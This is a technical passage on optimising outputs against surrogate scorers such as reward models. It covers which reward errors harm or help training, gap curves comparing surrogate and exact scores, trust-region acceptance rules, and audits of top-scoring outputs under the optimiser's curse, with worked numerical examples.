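### Reward errors that do no harm, or help

Shang and colleagues studied which reward errors matter in policy-gradient training, a form of reinforcement learning that makes an output more likely when its score is above the average for the model's current outputs. They divide errors into harmful, benign and beneficial ones:

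| Error in the reward used for training | Effect |
|---|---|
| A bad output scores higher than the best output | Harmful: training can settle on the bad output |
| A bad output scores above the starting average but below the best output, and is likelier than the best output at the start | Harmful: training can stall on it |
| An output's wrong score is below the starting average | Usually benign, unless it is the best output |
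| An output has a wrong score, but the model almost never produces it | Benign |
| A mediocre output scores too low, and is likelier than the best output at the start | Can be beneficial: training no longer stalls on it |

In one of their examples of the beneficial case, the best output has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and all the others have −1. Suppose the model initially produces the best output 1% of the time, the mediocre one 10% and bad ones 89%. The average true reward is then −0.8.

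In the simplest version of their model, the logit of an output (the number that determines its probability) grows at a rate of

π(y) × (r(y) − V)

where π(y) is the output's current probability, r(y) its reward and V the average reward. For the best output this is 0.01 × 1.8 = 0.018, and for the mediocre one it is 0.1 × 1.6 = 0.16. The mediocre output's logit grows nearly nine times as fast, because the model produces that output more often, and the best output becomes less likely.

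Once the mediocre output has almost all the probability, the average reward is close to 0.8 and progress nearly stops. If the best output's probability has fallen to 0.1%, its logit grows at 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0002, about 90 times more slowly than at the start.

If the training reward instead wrongly gives the mediocre output −1, the starting average becomes −0.98. The best output's rate is then 0.01 × 1.98 = 0.0198, and the mediocre output's is 0.1 × (−0.02) = −0.002, so probability moves directly to the best output. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough at the start.

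This error would still lower the realised fraction. If the trained model always gives the best output, the average training reward rises by 1.98 and the true average by 1.8, a fraction of 0.91. An error can therefore speed up real improvement while making the claimed gain slightly too large.

The team found a similar effect when training a 1.7-billion-parameter language model to follow two instructions at once. In one run, the model received half a point for each instruction it followed, and in another it received a point only for following both. When one instruction was much easier at the start, the model sometimes learned only that one with half points but learned both with the stricter reward. In other such cases, the stricter reward had no such advantage, and sometimes the half points worked better.

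The categories have so far helped only modestly in predicting results. Shang and colleagues changed the usual accuracy test for reward models to ignore ranking mistakes in which all the rejected answers scored below the language model's average. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each. The new measure usually predicted the true improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with that improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

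#### Which of these results apply to input gradients

The proofs concern policy gradients with a simple type of model and a single prompt, and not all of the results carry over to gradient ascent on an output. The result about rare outputs doesn't, because it depends on the factor π(y), which makes a policy gradient give little weight to outputs the model almost never produces. Gradient ascent on an image has no such factor, and it can reach images that no generator would make.

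The result about low scores has a closer counterpart in ascent on a surrogate. With small enough steps, the surrogate's score never falls, so ascent never visits outputs that the surrogate scores below the starting one. Errors that affect only those outputs do no harm. The ripple example is a counterpart to the beneficial case, because the surrogate's errors removed small peaks where direct ascent would have stopped.

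### Training the surrogate for its slope

An engineer can also train the surrogate to have an accurate gradient, as Momeni and colleagues do with their loss on neighbouring points. They tested this method on a simulated network of coupled oscillators, for which they could calculate the exact gradient.

With 1,000 training examples, the new loss cut the relative error of the gradient by more than 27% when the system had seven inputs and by more than 20% when it had ten. Cosine similarity with the exact gradient rose by more than 10% and 8%, respectively. Using more neighbours did not always help, and the best number depended on the task.

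They then used the surrogates for optimisation, refreshing them at every iteration. The results after 200 iterations were:

| Task | Inputs | Standard surrogate | Neighbour-trained surrogate | Comparison method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillators: distance from target (lower is better) | 10 | 0.114 | 0.066 | Exact gradient: 0.048 |
| Amplifier circuit: quality score (higher is better) | 10 | 8.86 | 9.62 | Random search: 7.63 |
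| Optical system: distance from target (lower is better) | 3,600 | 0.117 | 0.090 | Bayesian optimisation: 0.103 |

On the oscillator task, the neighbour-trained surrogate closed about 73% of the gap between the standard surrogate and the exact gradient. On the amplifier circuit, it did better after 50 iterations (9.01) than the standard surrogate after 200. Across the three tasks, it needed roughly 40% to 70% fewer exact evaluations to match the 200-iteration results of the standard surrogate or Bayesian optimisation.

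All these figures come from the exact simulators, and the surrogate supplies only the direction of each step. A bad gradient can still waste steps or make a design worse, but the surrogate's overestimates can't inflate the reported gains.

The comparison isolates the benefit of the new loss fairly well, because both surrogates had the same architecture and budget. It is less certain whether the loss would help with reward models, because the tasks were physics and engineering simulations and the method needs exact evaluations throughout the run, as the other refreshed surrogates do.

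The argument for the loss also assumes that neighbours are close together, but an image's nearest neighbour in the training data may be a quite different picture. A difference between two points constrains the slope only along the line that joins them, so ten neighbours constrain at most ten directions, and an image can have hundreds of thousands of inputs. The method improved results on the optical task, which had 3,600 inputs, so it doesn't need to cover every direction, but an image can have far more.

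Coarse scores also give almost no information about the slope between nearby outputs, because a judge that gives whole marks from 1 to 5 will usually give both the same mark. A probability-weighted average of the marks, like the Z-Reward judge's, would preserve smaller differences.

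## Re-scoring outputs with the exact model across optimisation steps

The image compression and language-model teams could tell when their surrogates became unreliable because they scored the same outputs with both the surrogate and the exact model during the run. An engineer can do this for any surrogate if the exact model can still be run, even if it is too slow to score every step. Plotting the mean surrogate score and the mean exact score of the same outputs against the optimisation step gives a gap curve.

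### The protocol

1. Choose the starting inputs, for example 100 prompts with one output each, without looking at either model's scores.
2. Run gradient ascent on the surrogate from every start, with the same step size and number of steps. Save the outputs at spaced steps, including step 0.
3. Score every saved output with both models.
4. Convert the surrogate's scores to the exact model's scale, using outputs that did not come from the run.
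5. For each start, subtract the scores at step 0 from the scores at every later saved step. This gives a claimed gain, an exact gain and a rise in the surrogate error.
6. Plot the mean of each quantity against the step, with confidence intervals.

Scores usually change fastest early on, so it makes sense to save outputs more often at the start, for example at steps 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200. With 100 starts, this schedule requires 900 exact scores, while scoring every step would require 20,100. If some runs end early, the engineer should carry their last output forward so that every point on the curve covers the same starts.

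Both models should score the output in the form that people will receive. Saving an ordinary image file, for instance, rounds each colour value to one of 256 levels, which can erase very small changes that had raised the surrogate's score.

### Putting both scores on one scale

For a surrogate trained on rankings, the engineer can fit a line to held-out outputs,

S = a + bR + error

and then use (S − a)/b in place of S. The constant a cancels when the engineer subtracts the step-0 score. So does any constant that differs from prompt to prompt, because both scores in each subtraction belong to the same prompt.

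The claimed gains depend on which score the line predicts. If S = R + error, and the error is unrelated to R and varies as much as R does, a least-squares line that predicts R from S has a slope of 0.5, because half the variation in S is error. Using that line would halve every claimed gain, so a run with a realised fraction of 0.5 would seem to have one of 1. The line that predicts S from R has a slope of 1, which correctly leaves the scores unchanged.

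### How many starts the comparison needs

The standard error of a mean change is the standard deviation of the change across starts divided by the square root of the number of starts. If the rise in error has a standard deviation of 0.2 across 100 starts, the mean rise has a standard error of 0.2/√100 = 0.02. Its 95% confidence interval extends about 0.04 either side, so an observed mean rise must exceed about 0.04 to be distinguishable from zero.

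To have an 80% chance of detecting a true mean rise of δ when the standard deviation is σ, the engineer needs about (2.8σ/δ)² starts. With σ = 0.2, that is about 125 starts for a rise of 0.05 and about 780 for a rise of 0.02.

Subtracting each start's own step-0 score makes these standard errors much smaller. Suppose exact scores have a standard deviation of 1 across prompts because some prompts are harder than others. Comparing 100 starting outputs with 100 final outputs for different prompts would then give a standard error of about 0.14, seven times as large.

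The same reasoning applies when comparing two later steps. Outputs from the same start tend to be similar, so the engineer should calculate each start's change between the two steps and average those changes, instead of checking whether the two steps' confidence intervals overlap.

### Reading the gap curve

When the two curves rise together, the outputs are improving by the exact model's standard as much as the surrogate's scores indicate. If the surrogate's curve rises faster, part of its measured gain is error, but the outputs are still improving by the exact model's standard as long as the exact curve rises. Once the exact curve turns down, further steps make the average output worse by that standard. If the exact curve rises faster than the surrogate's, the surrogate's scores underestimate the gains.

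The change between neighbouring saved steps reveals a problem sooner than the total change since the start. The earlier example with two coordinates, in which the surrogate lacked the exact model's penalty on v, gives these figures:

| Steps | Change in surrogate score | Change in exact score | Realised fraction, this step | Realised fraction since step 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.385 | 0.358 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
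| 2 to 3 | 0.172 | 0.135 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| 4 to 5 | 0.085 | 0.038 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| 5 to 6 | 0.064 | 0.011 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| 6 to 7 | 0.050 | −0.008 | −0.16 | 0.74 |

From step 6 to step 7, the surrogate's score rises by 0.050 while the exact score falls by 0.008, even though the cumulative realised fraction at step 6 still looks healthy at about 0.78.

Small steps produce small changes, though, and real measurements are noisy. With a standard error of 0.02, a fall of 0.008 would be undetectable, while the fall of 0.103 between steps 6 and 10 would be about five standard errors. The surrogate error is an earlier sign. It rises by 0.048, more than two standard errors, between steps 4 and 5 alone, while the exact score is still going up, so the rise in error is worth plotting as its own curve.

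### Three controls

A widening gap doesn't show why the error rose. The random moves described earlier show how much of the rise comes from unfamiliarity alone. Tiwari and colleagues made a similar comparison when they added tokens to solutions to raise a reward model's score. Random tokens gave scattered, low scores, while optimised tokens gave a broad region of high ones, so unfamiliar text alone was not enough to produce high scores.

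Random moves can also raise the error as much as ascent does. By step 10 in the two-coordinate example, ascent has moved the output by 1.02 units and raised the error by 0.50. Random moves of the same length raise the error by 0.52 on average, so the surrogate overrates distant outputs in general. But they also lower the surrogate's score by 0.52 on average, so nobody would select those outputs. This comparison with random moves helps to explain the error, but the surrogate still overstates the gain from ascent.

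As another control, the engineer can draw many ordinary samples from the generator for the same prompts, keep those whose surrogate scores match the optimised outputs' scores, and run the exact model on them. If the optimised outputs average 8 on the surrogate and 5 on the exact model, while the matched samples average 8 and 7, then selecting for high surrogate scores accounts for 1 point of overrating, and the other 2 points are specific to the outputs that ascent produced. If the generator produces nothing that scores 8, the engineer can make the comparison at an earlier step, where the two sets of surrogate scores still overlap.

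The last control tests the surrogate's gradient directly. Let g be the surrogate's gradient at a saved output x, rescaled to length 1. The exact model's slope in that direction is approximately

[R(x + hg) − R(x − hg)] / (2h)

for a small distance h. A positive result means that a small enough step along the surrogate's gradient would raise the exact score. At step 5 of the example the exact slope is 0.22, and at step 6 it is −0.03, although the surrogate's own slope there is 0.72. The test therefore predicts the fall before the optimiser takes the step.

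Each test measures a single direction, so it needs only two exact scores, however many numbers the output contains. Jiang, Adigun and colleagues (2020) used a similar test to train models in *Optimizing Black-box Metrics with Adaptive Surrogates*. They perturbed a model's weights, measured how an exact metric and several surrogate losses changed together, and used the results to decide how much each surrogate should count in the next update.

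If the distance h is large, curvature distorts the result. If it is tiny, noise and coarse increments in the exact scores can hide the difference, though averaging over many outputs helps.

### False alarms and missed failures

#### Scores with a ceiling

A surrogate that returns a probability can't score an output above 1. A rise from 0.98 to 0.99 on that scale is a rise from 3.9 to 4.6 in log-odds, the scale a Bradley–Terry model uses. If the exact model's scores have no upper limit, its gains will look larger than the surrogate's when the surrogate's score is near 1, and averaging across outputs can then hide a rise in error elsewhere.

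The opposite combination, an exact model capped at 5 marks and a surrogate with no upper limit, causes false alarms because the gap keeps widening after the outputs have earned full marks. A curved conversion between the scores, fitted on held-out outputs, corrects both problems within the range of the held-out data. Beyond the highest held-out score, any conversion is a guess, so it helps to mark on the plot where the run passes that score.

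One check that needs no common scale is to count the starts for which the surrogate's score rose between two saved steps while the exact model's score fell. If the surrogate's scores were only a stretched or flattened version of the exact model's, the count would be zero.

#### A noisy exact model

A judge that writes out its reasoning may score the same answer 6 one time and 7 the next. If repeated scores of one output have a standard deviation of 0.3, this noise gives each measured change a standard deviation of 0.42. Real variation of 0.2 between starts brings the total to 0.47, so the standard error over 100 starts grows from 0.02 to 0.047. A real rise in error of 0.05 could then easily go unnoticed.

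Scoring each output ten times and averaging reduces the standard error to 0.024. Using 1,000 starts with one score each takes the same number of exact scores and reduces it to 0.015. Adding starts is therefore better for estimating an average, while repeating scores is better for deciding about a particular output.

#### Scores from the last step only

In the two-coordinate example, re-scoring only step 10 would show an exact gain of 0.74, which might seem good, but it would miss the higher gain of 0.84 at step 6. Re-scoring only step 20 would suggest that the surrogate was useless, even though stopping earlier would have given most of the possible improvement.

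#### Averages that hide a few bad runs

The mean gain can be positive even when some outputs got worse, and the median may not reflect those outputs at all. If 95 of 100 runs gain exactly what the surrogate predicts and the other five badly damage their outputs, the median rise in error is zero. Plotting every run as a thin line behind the average makes the five failures easy to see, as does reporting the share of starts whose exact score fell.

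### When decoded text scores differently

As with the discrete designs described earlier, gradient ascent on text usually changes continuous numbers, and converting them back into tokens can change the score. *∇-Reasoner* (2026) uses the reward model's gradient to optimise the logits from which a language model samples its tokens, and does this while the language model is answering. *Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow* (2026) describes ascent on embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside a language model, which are converted back to tokens only at the end.

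The optimised vectors may not correspond to any real token. The simplest decoding method, defined in *Prompt Waywardness* (2021), replaces each vector with the token whose embedding has the highest dot product with it.

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) illustrates how much freedom the vectors add. The experiment optimised a suffix of 20 vectors, which nobody could type as text, to push a language model's internal activations towards a target associated with German. At the lower of two strengths, one model produced German for 97% of prompts and another for 93%, well above the rates for suffixes made of real tokens.

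#### Separating decoding loss from surrogate error

Let z be the optimised vectors and D(z) the decoded text. An exact model that reads only text can't score z, so the engineer needs three scores: the surrogate's score for the vectors, the surrogate's score for the decoded text, and the exact score for the decoded text. They are related by

S(z) − R(D(z)) = [S(z) − S(D(z))] + [S(D(z)) − R(D(z))]

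The difference S(z) − S(D(z)) is the decoding loss, and S(D(z)) − R(D(z)) is the surrogate error on real text. If S(z) = 9, S(D(z)) = 6 and R(D(z)) = 5.5, the total shortfall is 3.5, of which 3 is decoding loss and 0.5 is surrogate error. Someone who compared only S(z) with R(D(z)) would attribute the whole 3.5 to surrogate error on real text. Measuring S(D(z)) as well takes one more run of the surrogate, which requires little compute.

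Decoding loss can still reflect a fault in the surrogate. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (2026) points out that reward models are not trained on such in-between vectors. A high score for z may therefore be an ordinary surrogate error at a point that corresponds to no text. The distinction matters mainly for choosing a remedy, because retraining the surrogate on exact scores of decoded text should reduce its error on text but may leave the scores of undecoded vectors as inflated as before.

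Several methods reduce decoding loss during the run. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (2023) replaces the current vectors with their nearest real tokens before calculating each gradient, then applies that gradient to the original vectors. Every score is therefore for text that someone could write, but the gradient is calculated at a slightly different point from the one the optimiser updates. The entropy-aware method uses continuous vectors where the language model is confident about a token and sampled real tokens where it is uncertain.

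Another approach is to train the surrogate on the vectors themselves. Han, Hu and Liu (2026) do this in *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models*, using a language model that generates embeddings and decodes them only at its last step. They train a critic network to predict eventual reward from the intermediate embeddings, and they keep updating it as the language model changes.

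The engineer should save the decoded text and have each model retokenise it, because the exact model may use a different vocabulary, and even the surrogate may not split the text back into the same tokens that the optimiser found.

### When to stop

The engineer can use the gap curve to decide when to stop. At every saved step, they compare the mean exact score with the best so far. They end the run after two checks in a row without an improvement and return the outputs from the best step. In the two-coordinate example, checking every two steps would end the run at step 10 and return the output from step 6, with an exact score of 0.841. Checking every five steps would end it at step 15 and return the output from step 5, with a score of 0.830, so the spacing makes little difference to the score in this example.

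Further exact scoring may not be worthwhile once improvements become small. *Surrogate-Based Local Minimization*, part of the manual for Sandia National Laboratories' engineering optimisation program Dakota, describes a rule that ends the search once the relative improvement has stayed below a tolerance for several iterations in a row.

If the exact model is noisy, the best of ten saved steps probably scored highest partly by luck. Scoring the chosen outputs again gives a fairer estimate, and using new starting points also tests whether the chosen step works for other inputs. Auditing the highest-scoring outputs raises further selection problems.

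### The trust-region rule from engineering design

The stopping rule uses exact scores only to end the run. Engineers who design aircraft and structures have long used them to control the run as well. In the late 1990s, Alexandrov, Dennis and colleagues, in *A Trust Region Framework for Managing the Use of Approximation Models*, adapted the trust-region method described earlier to cheap models of any kind. After each cycle, the ratio of actual to predicted improvement, which is the realised fraction for that cycle, determines how far the next cycle may move from the current design. Alexandrov and colleagues accept any design that improves the exact score. They give typical thresholds of 0.10 and 0.75: below 0.10 the permitted distance shrinks, above 0.75 it can grow, and in between it stays about the same. Dakota uses a slightly different set of rules:

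| Actual ÷ predicted improvement | New design | Permitted distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or less | Reject | Shrink |
| Above 0, up to 0.25 | Accept | Shrink |
| Between 0.25 and 0.75, or above 1.25 | Accept | Keep |
| From 0.75 to 1.25 | Accept | Enlarge |

The rules typically halve or double the distance. The two sets of rules differ when the exact score improves far more than predicted. Alexandrov and colleagues then allow longer steps, since the extra improvement does no harm to the search, while Dakota treats it as a sign that the surrogate is only moderately accurate.

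In the two-coordinate example, the ratio for the move from step 5 to step 6 is 0.18, so Dakota's rules would accept the move and halve the distance. They would reject the move from step 6 to step 7. If the exact model is noise-free, no accepted step can lower the exact score, however bad the surrogate is.

In theory, accepting every improvement, however small, can keep the search from settling at an optimum. *Structural conditions on trust-region radius updates. Part I* describes a one-dimensional example in which the search cycles among three points, two of which are not candidates for an optimum. Requiring the ratio to exceed a small positive number gives a stronger guarantee that the search settles where the exact function is flat.

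#### What the guarantee requires

Rejecting a step and shrinking the region makes sense only if the surrogate is more accurate over shorter distances, an assumption that *A trust-region framework for optimization using Hermite kernel surrogate models* states explicitly. Alexandrov and colleagues ensure this by requiring the surrogate to match both the exact score and the exact gradient at the current design. An engineer can easily match the score by adding a constant to the surrogate, but can't match the gradient when the exact model is a judge that has none.

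Other versions relax the condition. According to *A globally convergent method to accelerate large-scale optimization using on-the-fly model hyperreduction* (2022), many trust-region methods need the two models to agree at the current design, either exactly or within a set tolerance. The paper's method only requires a suitable error bound to exist, even if its value is unknown. A frozen copy of a reward model may not meet even this weaker requirement.

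In the two-coordinate example, the surrogate's gradient doesn't match the exact model's. At step 6, it points in a direction that lowers the exact score, so even the shortest step along it makes the output worse. The method keeps rejecting steps and halving their length until the output barely moves. At that point the trust-region rule has in effect stopped the optimisation, and the engineer has to refresh the surrogate to make more progress. Alexandrov and colleagues similarly suggest that poor predictions can be a reason to switch to a more accurate surrogate, and very good predictions a reason to try one that needs less compute.

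An engineer with many similar problems can also train a policy to decide when to run the exact model. In *Simulating, Fast and Slow*, Bakker, Massoli and colleagues (2024) trained a policy that chooses at each step whether to follow the current surrogate's gradient or first run a slow simulator and retrain the surrogate. Its inputs are the current design, the number of steps and simulator calls so far, and how much three surrogates disagree. The policy used up to ten times fewer simulator calls than the comparison methods, not counting the calls needed to train it.

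### A 2026 test of checked surrogate steps

*Why and When Neural Networks Improve Local Approximation in Optimization* (Bian and Xie, August 2026) reports how often such checks accept a neural surrogate's steps. The base method minimises a function without access to its gradient, estimating it from differences between exact evaluations. After each successful step, a small neural network trained on the run's history proposes further steps, and the method accepts each one only if it lowers the exact function by a required amount. This test is simpler than the trust-region ratio but has the same purpose.

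The 117 noise-free test problems combined 13 standard functions with three input sizes (4, 8 and 16) and three starting points. Of 10,650 proposals, 7,488 (70.3%) passed the check against the exact function. The base method alone solved 67 problems to high accuracy, and adding the checked proposals raised this to 84. The base method solved only 65 when the surrogate's gradient replaced its own estimates.

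The acceptance rate depended heavily on how the surrogate was trained. The successful version learned to match both function values and estimated gradients. Without gradient training, the acceptance rate fell to 0.148 and the number of solved problems fell to 66. This supports training a surrogate's gradients directly, at least with few inputs.

An established program that fits quadratic models to exact evaluations solved 103 of these problems, more than the surrogate-assisted method did. Adding the surrogate to the team's own quadratic method lowered its total from 88 to 86, which suggests that the checked proposals mainly made up for a weak base method.

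#### The noisy simulation

Bian and Xie also tried to reduce the cost of a four-product inventory in a simulator with random demand. A single simulation of the starting policy gave an average cost of about 222, with a standard deviation of 3.5. Over 30 runs, the surrogate produced only 31 proposals, of which five passed the exact test, a rate of 0.161.

With so few proposals, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 34%. The inventory problem also differs from the test functions in more than its noise. A separate experiment better isolates the effect of noise by adding increasing amounts of it to standard functions. The acceptance rate fell from 0.843 to 0.520, while the number of proposals fell from 18,682 to 152. Most of the damage came from the base method, which stalled because it could no longer distinguish real improvements from noise, so the surrogate was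 rarely used to make proposals.

In the inventory problem, the original method estimated slopes by finite differences between points about 0.14 apart. Noise gave each estimate an error of around 35, when the true slopes were of order one. A test of a noisy judge along the surrogate's gradient could fail for the same reason if the step size h is too small.

Redesigning the method for noise lowered the cost by a median of 10.4 compared with the original base method. The most important change was averaging ten simulations per evaluation; going back to one raised the cost by 12.7. Requiring an improvement to exceed its standard error made no detectable difference. For a noisy reward model, this suggests averaging repeated scores before designing a more elaborate acceptance test. Adding the surrogate to the redesigned method produced a median change of zero.

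#### Which measurements predicted acceptance

On the noise-free problems, the best predictor was the length of the surrogate's gradient divided by the length of the finite-difference gradient. The acceptance rate averaged 0.415 when this ratio was below 2 and 0.076 when it was above 2. The acceptance rate at the previous iteration was nearly as good a predictor. Agreement between the directions of the two gradients was a much weaker one, with a rank correlation of 0.19.

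However, using the length ratio to skip doubtful proposals did not help. A rejected proposal wastes one exact evaluation, while an accepted one saves the base method a whole gradient estimate, so even a proposal that was unlikely to be accepted was usually worth testing.

Bian and Xie also found that a neural surrogate is more accurate within a smaller region. Within a radius of 3.2 around the starting point, the largest gradient error was typically 1.57 times the length of a typical exact gradient. Within a radius of 0.01, it was 0.055 times that length, but the last sevenfold reduction in radius had lowered it only from 0.075. Some gradient error remains at any distance, and near an optimum, where the exact gradient is small, it can be enough to point the next step the wrong way.

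## Which outputs to re-score, and how many

A gap curve averages over all the outputs in a run, but people usually keep only the few with the highest scores. When those scores come from the surrogate, its errors tend to be larger on the outputs they keep than on the rest. An engineer who can compute only a few hundred exact scores has to choose between re-scoring random outputs and re-scoring the top-scoring ones.

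### Why accuracy on random outputs is a poor guide

Engineers often judge a surrogate by its R² on held-out outputs, the share of the variance in the exact scores that the surrogate accounts for. Ma and Zhao (2026) prove in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* that a surrogate can have an R² as close to 1 as you like and still rank the worst output in the pool highest.

Their proof uses a pool in which half the outputs have an exact score of 1 and half have 0. Suppose the pool has 10,000 outputs and the surrogate scores all of them correctly except one bad output, which it scores at 1.1. Its R² is 0.9995, but it ranks the bad output first. A surrogate that is wrong only in scale, like the earlier S = 2R, still picks the best output even if its R² is negative.

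### The optimiser's curse

The outputs a surrogate scores highest can be worse than their scores suggest, even when the surrogate has no bias. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that if people choose the alternative with the highest estimated value, its true value will on average be lower than the estimate, even if every estimate is right on average. This happens because choosing the highest estimate favours overestimated alternatives as well as valuable ones.

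If three alternatives are equally good and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is 0.85 too high on average. This overestimate shrinks when the true values differ, because the errors then determine the choice less often. A 2007 correction by Smith and Winkler gives an average overestimate of 0.54 when neighbouring true values are 1 apart and 0.07 when they are 3 apart, replacing the original paper's figures of 0.22 and 0.00.

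Suppose the exact scores of a generator's outputs are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the surrogate's errors are independent of them and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Surrogate scores then have a standard deviation of √(1 + 0.25) = 1.118. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.508 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest surrogate score among 100 outputs averages 2.508 × 1.118 = 2.80. Exact scores account for 1/1.25 = 80% of the variance in surrogate scores, so on average 2.24 of the 2.80 is the output's exact score and 0.56 is the surrogate's error.

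The surrogate's error still averages zero over the whole pool, but its error on the output it scores highest averages 0.34 in a pool of 10 and 0.72 in a pool of 1,000. Choosing by surrogate is worthwhile here even so, because a random output has an expected exact score of 0 and the best of the 100 by exact score would average only 2.51.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a general formula for the overstatement:

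(1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here h² is the share of the variance in measured scores that reflects real differences, σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, and κ is the expected maximum of that many standard normal draws. In the example, h²σκ = 0.2 × 1.118 × 2.508 = 0.56.

Smith and Winkler propose correcting the estimates with Bayesian methods. In this example, that means multiplying the winner's surrogate score by 0.8, which lowers it from 2.80 to 2.24. The engineer can estimate this factor from exact scores of random outputs if the errors of high-scoring outputs follow the same pattern as those of other outputs.

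A rule that keeps only apparent improvements has a similar effect. Suppose a change lowers the exact score by 1, and the measurement of its effect has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The change will seem to help about 16% of the time, and in those cases the measurement will overstate its effect by 1.53 on average.

### Ascent reaches errors that random samples don't contain

The generator produces an output as good as the best of 100 random ones about once in 100 draws, but gradient ascent can reach outputs the generator would almost never produce. In the earlier two-coordinate example, the coordinate v reached 1.0 at step 20, ten standard deviations from its training mean. A value that extreme occurs about once in 10²³ random outputs.

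The Bayesian correction fails there too. That surrogate accounted for about 97% of the variance in exact scores on the training data, so a correction factor estimated from random outputs would reduce the predicted gain by only a few per cent, even though none of the gain at step 20 was real.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) proves a similar result without gradients. In its noiseless example, a model is accurate, stable and calibrated on data from randomly assigned treatments. The true outcome is best at a treatment level t₀ between 0 and 1, but the model recommends level 1, where the true outcome is zero. The model overestimates the outcome there by (1 + t₀)/2 times the best possible outcome, or 95% of it when t₀ is 0.9. The paper attributes the error to optimisation, which moves the treatment to a region where the model is much less accurate.

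Choosing the ascent run with the highest surrogate score favours runs with large surrogate errors, so it adds to the error the ascent has already produced. This effect is called the optimiser's curse. Suppose 20 runs on one prompt raise the surrogate error by 2 points on average, and the final exact scores and final errors vary independently between runs, each with a standard deviation of 0.3. The run with the highest surrogate score then has an expected error about 0.40 above the average, so its error has risen by about 2.4 points.

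Choosing the step with the highest surrogate score is worse. With small enough steps, the surrogate's score never falls, so this rule always returns the last step, however far the exact score has dropped.

Exact scores avoid that problem, but noise in them still favours steps that scored well by chance. If ten saved steps are equally good and each measured mean has an independent error of 0.03, the step with the highest measured mean will, on average, seem about 0.046 better than it is. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) hides the test outcomes from the optimiser to avoid this bias when evaluating learned decision rules.

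### How the winner's error grows with the size of the pool

Ma and Zhao give a limit that doesn't depend on how the exact scores vary. If the surrogate's errors average zero and have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the winner's expected overrating in a pool of N is at most

2σ√(ln N)

With σ = 0.5 and N = 100, the limit is 2.15, well above the 0.56 in the example. The limit has to cover pools in which all the exact scores are equal and the winner depends only on the errors. With normal errors, the winner's expected error in such a pool would be 1.25. Ma and Zhao prove that the overrating grows in proportion to √(ln N) in that case, so no limit that grows more slowly is possible without further assumptions.

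The growth is slow. Going from 100 outputs to 10,000 raises √(ln N) by only 41%.

Rare, large errors can do more damage, even in a pool of random outputs. If the surrogate overrates a fraction p of outputs by more than some tolerance, the chance that a pool of N contains at least one of them is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is roughly Np when Np is small. If p is 1% and N is 100, the chance is 63%. In the worst case, the surrogate scores these outputs above all the others, so the top-scoring output is one of them whenever the pool contains any.

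### Re-scoring only the winners

Ma and Zhao's alternative to checking random outputs is to imitate the way the surrogate will be used:

1. Draw a fresh pool of N outputs.
2. Use the surrogate to pick the winner.
3. Run the exact model on the winner alone.
4. Record a failure if the surrogate overrates the winner by more than the tolerance.

Each round is an independent trial with the same chance of failure. If that chance were 1%, the probability of 299 rounds without a failure would be 0.99²⁹⁹, which is just under 5%. So if about 300 rounds produce no failures, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

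Checking random outputs takes N times as many exact scores to guarantee the same thing, because the engineer has to allow for the worst case in which every overrated output wins. With a pool of 100, that means showing that the surrogate overrates no more than about one output in 10,000. If no check finds a failure, the numbers needed for 95% confidence are:

| Highest acceptable failure rate for winners | Checks on winners | Checks on random outputs, for a pool of 100 |
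|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 2,844 |
| 5% | 59 | 5,841 |
| 1% | 299 | 29,808 |

A good surrogate can still fail this audit by chance. If its winners fail 0.5% of the time, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 rounds without a failure. To allow one failure with the same guarantee, an engineer needs 473 rounds.

#### A minimum score for future winners

Engineers often care more about whether an output is good enough than about the size of the error. Given exact scores for 120 winners, Ma and Zhao set a minimum at the 12th lowest score. They prove that, with 95% confidence, at most 20% of future winners will score below it.

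They compared this with a standard method that uses random outputs to set a safety margin below the surrogate's score. Both methods used 120 exact scores and aimed for a 20% failure rate. Across 16 combinations of task, surrogate and training data, the minimum based on winners failed at most 15% of the time. The margin based on random outputs worked about as intended on other random outputs, but failed up to 99% of the time on winners.

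Noise in the exact model's scores weakens the guarantee. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, lowering the minimum by about 0.73 keeps the permitted failure rate at 25% without more rounds. Averaging four scores per winner halves the reduction needed.

#### Good outputs that the surrogate overlooks

An audit for overrating can't show whether the surrogate missed a better output. Ma and Zhao measure this loss as regret, which is the best exact score in the pool minus the winner's exact score. Limiting regret takes many more exact scores, because the surrogate may score excellent outputs low, and the winners provide no information about those outputs.

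For a pool of 100, their method needs at least 5,990 exact scores to certify that regret exceeds the tolerance no more than 10% of the time. They prove that no other audit can do much better in the worst case. An engineer who only wants to know whether the chosen outputs are as good as they seem doesn't need that many scores.

### Tests on tasks with known answers

Ma and Zhao tested the theory on three tasks for which they had the exact score of every candidate. In two, the candidates were settings for a machine-learning program, with 1,152 for a model trained on diabetes data and 576 for one trained on breast-cancer data. The third used NAS-Bench-201, a table of 15,625 neural network designs with their measured accuracy on small photographs. The surrogates were standard regression models, such as random forests and ridge regression (a linear model that penalises large weights).

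Two ridge surrogates for the breast-cancer task shared the same training method and type of data. The first overrated 24.7% of random candidates by more than the tolerance, and the second overrated 25.2%. With a pool of 1,000, the highest-scoring candidates failed in 0% of cases for the first surrogate and 100% for the second.

The diabetes task gave similar results. Ten ridge surrogates each overrated between 28% and 33% of random candidates. In large pools, the winners from four of them almost always failed, while the winners from five others failed less than 1% of the time. Random forests overrated up to a third of random candidates, but their winners almost never failed in the largest pools. The winners' failure rate depended on whether the overrated candidates were also the highest-scoring ones, which a random audit doesn't measure.

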